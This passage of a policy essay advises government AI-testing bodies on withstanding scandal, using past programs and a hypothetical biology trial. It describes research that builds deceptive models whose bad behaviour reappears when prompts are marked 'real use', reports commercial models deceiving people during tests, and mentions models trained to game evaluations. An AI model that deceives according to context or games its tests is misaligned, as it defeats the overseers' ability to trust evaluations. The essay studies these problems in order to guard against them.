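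*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from Anthropic researchers, describes one such experiment. Researchers instruct a model to pursue a bad goal, such as telling users that the AI hates them, and mark every prompt as either training or real use. They then train the model to be helpful and honest, change the mark to "real use", and see whether the bad behaviour returns. If ordinary training removed the behaviour from every such model, this kind of deception would be less worrying. If the behaviour survived, researchers could test other remedies on the deceptive model.

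The same proposal responds to the objection that this work builds models more dangerous than any that would otherwise exist. It argues that the models of the time were too weak to do serious harm, that researchers would only adjust existing models, and that nobody would release the results. The first argument was reasonable in 2023 but no longer holds, because by July 2026 commercial models that nobody had trained to misbehave were deceiving real people during tests.

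Deliberately building deceptive models for research can still be worthwhile, because a safety method that has never been tested on one is hard to trust. This research is easiest to justify when the fault being studied is likely to appear in ordinary models anyway and a weak model is enough to study it. A government evaluator that does this research should approve it separately and keep it apart from routine testing.

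### How much confidence do the eight measures deserve?

"Moderate" in the table means that there is a plausible reason the measure would work and at least one case supports it. We can't have high confidence in any of these measures, because nobody has compared similar programs with and without that measure.

| Measure | Supporting case | Main cost | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check public examples and wording in advance | The sample bet on an assassination that sank the Policy Analysis Market (PAM) | A few days' work and some vivid examples | Moderate |
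| Tell legislators early | Senator Wyden's complaint that DARPA had not answered his questions about PAM | Staff time and a possible early veto | Low |
| Disclose incidents first | AISI's report on its own incident within a week | Embarrassment, and details that might help attackers | Moderate |
| Agree conditions for pausing and restarting | AISI's nine-week halt, compared with three years for gain-of-function research | Having to stop at a bad moment | Moderate |
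| Keep the riskiest work separable | Four projects that outlived Total Information Awareness (TIA) | Duplicate staff and equipment | Moderate |
| Secure a legal mandate and stable funding | The longer lives of US agencies created by statute | Years of bargaining and less flexibility | Moderate for an agency, low for one project |
| Have agencies that use the results | The Army's support for the Human Terrain System | Users who steer the questions | Moderate |
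| Spread the work across several evaluators | A program similar to TIA that continued after TIA closed | More money and more places for a leak | Low |

Teams can check their wording by showing the public material to people who dislike the program and asking them for the worst accurate headline. If the headline describes something the work doesn't need, the team should remove that part. PAM, for example, could have dropped its bets on named leaders. AISI has to switch off safeguards to do its work, so it needs a short answer ready for critics. Changing only the name doesn't help, as DARPA found when it renamed TIA.

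The evaluator should tell legislators about that worst headline before they read it in a newspaper. IFP, another think tank, reports that briefings on advanced AI in the United States are infrequent and tend to be "high-level and sanitized" because the government has too few experts to give them. An early briefing also lets an opponent object while changes are easy to make. Confidence in this recommendation is low because DARPA gave Congress the report it wanted about TIA on time and still lost the vote.

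After an incident, an evaluator should contain the problem, warn the people affected and then publish an account of what happened. It can hold back technical details that would help an attacker. It should also look for similar cases it missed. AISI, for example, committed to auditing its past evaluations. AISI was well received, but an evaluator may not be if its accident does lasting harm.

Pause conditions should state what stops a test, who decides whether to restart it, and the deadline for that decision. A cyber team might agree to stop every run with internet access if an agent contacts anyone outside the test. The runs could restart once an outside reviewer has watched the new controls block the same behaviour. Without a deadline, a pause can drag on, as it has for the suspended tuberculosis projects.

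Separating risky work means giving it its own staff, budget line and approval. AISI's incident report says that its evaluations outside the cyber ranges already had fine-grained network controls, so only the cyber ranges needed new ones. But separation can also let risky work continue without its safeguards. When Congress broke up TIA, some search tools survived and the privacy research did not. Safeguards should therefore share a budget line with the work they restrain, so that nobody can cut one without the other.

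Transformer argues that putting the US centre's duties into law would help protect it from a hostile administration and might attract skilled staff. However, a law can lock in duties that soon become outdated, and the statistical evidence for legal protection is about whole agencies rather than units within them. The centre's funding is a separate problem. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything in the government's AI plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. It now has about $15 million, and the president has requested $27 million for 2027. IFP was arguing for a larger budget, but even its minimal estimate is well above the centre's current funding.

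Other agencies could also buy evaluations from the centre. IFP treats this as a stopgap because the sums would be small, but an agency that pays for a test probably wants the answer. IFP expects the centre to develop some tests with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which know more about biological and nuclear weapons. A customer may prefer a convenient result or classify an awkward one, so the evaluator should keep the right to choose its methods and to publish at least a summary.

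Several evaluators can check one another's work, and the others can continue if one closes. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that adding independent assessors to the US system would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the research centres it has in mind already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Companies may be less willing to work with several evaluators, since each extra copy of an unreleased model increases the risk of theft.

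Having several evaluators also gives less protection than it seems to, because a single scandal over AI testing could close them all at once. Gain-of-function research was spread over many laboratories and grants, and the government still suspended about 40 projects together. If three evaluators each had an independent 10 percent chance of closing in a given year, all three would close in the same year only once in 1,000 years on average, but a shared cause would make that more likely.

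### A biology trial's first 72 hours

A government that wants to know whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology can't settle the question with written tests of AI models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that such tests provide no strong evidence that AI lets amateurs make biological weapons, largely because the tests reveal little either way. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) also examines the gap between such tests and an estimate of real danger.

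The government therefore recruits 300 volunteers with no laboratory training. Half can use an AI model, and the rest only an ordinary search engine. They all attempt eight tasks with a harmless strain of bacteria in a supervised teaching laboratory. After 120 people have finished, a newspaper runs the headline "Government uses AI to train amateur bioweapon makers".

| Time | What happens | Decisions still open |
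|---|---|---|
| Monday, 6 a.m. | The story appears | Whether to hold that day's sessions; who speaks for the trial |
| Monday noon | Reporters ask what the volunteers handled | Whether to publish the task list at once or check it first |
| Tuesday, 6 a.m. | A senior legislator demands cancellation | Whether the minister defends, pauses or ends the trial |
| Tuesday, 10 p.m. | A safety check finds that one task teaches a skill with dangerous uses | Whether to drop the task or stop everything; whom to tell first |
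| Thursday, 6 a.m. | Outside reviewers report | Whether to resume, extend the pause or end the trial |

On Monday morning nobody in charge knows whether the story is right. The trial's director should postpone the day's sessions, because volunteers can come back next week. Ending the trial would be much harder to reverse once staff and volunteers had left. The first statement should answer the accusation. If the director has confirmed that the bacteria were harmless, it should begin with that. Explaining why the research is valuable can wait, since that kind of defence didn't help PAM.

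By noon the director will want to publish the task list. It is better to have a biosecurity specialist read it first, even if that takes a few more hours, because a false reassurance would do more damage than the delay.

Looking at the results so far and announcing them would make the trial's future depend on whether they suited the government. The director will also be tempted to do this, because announcing that AI had made no difference might end the story. But early results would be unreliable. Suppose 20 percent of novices can complete the tasks without AI and 35 percent can with it. By the usual standard of statistical significance, the full trial would have about an 83 percent chance of detecting that difference, compared with about 45 percent if it stopped after 120 people.

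On Tuesday the decision passes to the minister. The Pentagon cancelled PAM at about this stage. The minister is in a stronger position if officials briefed the legislator months earlier. It also helps if the minister can name a user, such as a health department that will use the results to decide whether to demand stronger safeguards on AI models. If no department will say publicly that it needs the results, the minister should consider ending the trial. Otherwise the minister can announce a pause, with a named reviewer and a decision due on Thursday, which responds to critics and leaves the minister free to continue, change or end the trial.

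Tuesday night's discovery means the newspaper was partly right. Officials should tell the volunteers and the legislator first, then publish the finding without describing the skill in detail. If the designers kept the tasks separate, they can drop this task for both groups and still compare the results on the other seven. If later tasks build on it, the trial has to stop until someone redesigns it.

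The trial should then resume only if the reviewers judge that the remaining tasks teach volunteers nothing more dangerous than an ordinary introductory course would, and that a decision about AI safeguards depends on the result. If the reviewers need longer, the minister should set another date.

### Is survival the wrong aim?

Critics can object that this advice teaches officials to outlast public opposition. Some programs ought to end, and elected politicians are entitled to end them even when specialists disagree. Shielding programs from politics can also remove accountability. The military kept using the Human Terrain System through years of documented fraud and harassment. The classified budget that preserved some of TIA's tools also prevented voters from learning what happened to them.

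The objection holds for careful wording, a legal mandate and loyal users, which protect a bad program about as well as a good one. Prompt disclosure, written pause conditions and outside evaluators expose a program to more scrutiny, so they mainly help one that can withstand it. A testing organisation that seeks the first group of measures should also accept the second. A legal mandate, for example, could include a duty to publish and lapse after five years unless legislators renew it.

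Testing organisations should aim for enough time for someone to check the accusations against them, rather than for survival. Neither PAM nor TIA got that time. A few weeks would have been enough to examine PAM's design, and politicians could still have cancelled it afterwards.

### Signs that a test should end

Evaluators should write down, before a test begins, what would persuade them to give it up. Reasonable signs include:

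- **No result would change a decision.** The evaluator can ask its users beforehand what they would do after each possible finding. If the answer is always the same, the test is worth nothing to them, however well it works.
- **Every new model gets nearly full marks.** The test then can't tell a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. IFP assumes that a good test can run for many years before it needs major changes, but Epoch AI found that public biology tests wear out quickly, so evaluators should plan for a shorter life.
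- **Developers have trained their models to pass.** *Model evaluation for extreme risks* compares this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and suggests keeping some questions private. A model that does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones has probably learned the test.
- **A safer method gives the same answer.** Once a simulated internet reveals the same behaviour as the real one, the real one is an unnecessary risk.
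- **The same kind of accident happens again after a repair.** The evaluator has then misunderstood the cause, or cannot control the work.
- **A bad result could not come out.** If a company or a minister can block any unfavourable finding, the test mainly lends the model a good name it may not deserve.
- **The work creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, and the staff cannot show that they can contain it.** This applies mostly to research that trains models to misbehave.

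The people who run a test should not be the only ones to judge it. They are attached to the work, and those who worry least about its risks are the most likely to have taken it up. An outside panel could check the list of signs once a year and publish its answers. Most of these signs would justify ending only one test, and the evaluator could move the staff and money to another. Blocked findings are more serious because they would undermine every test the organisation runs.
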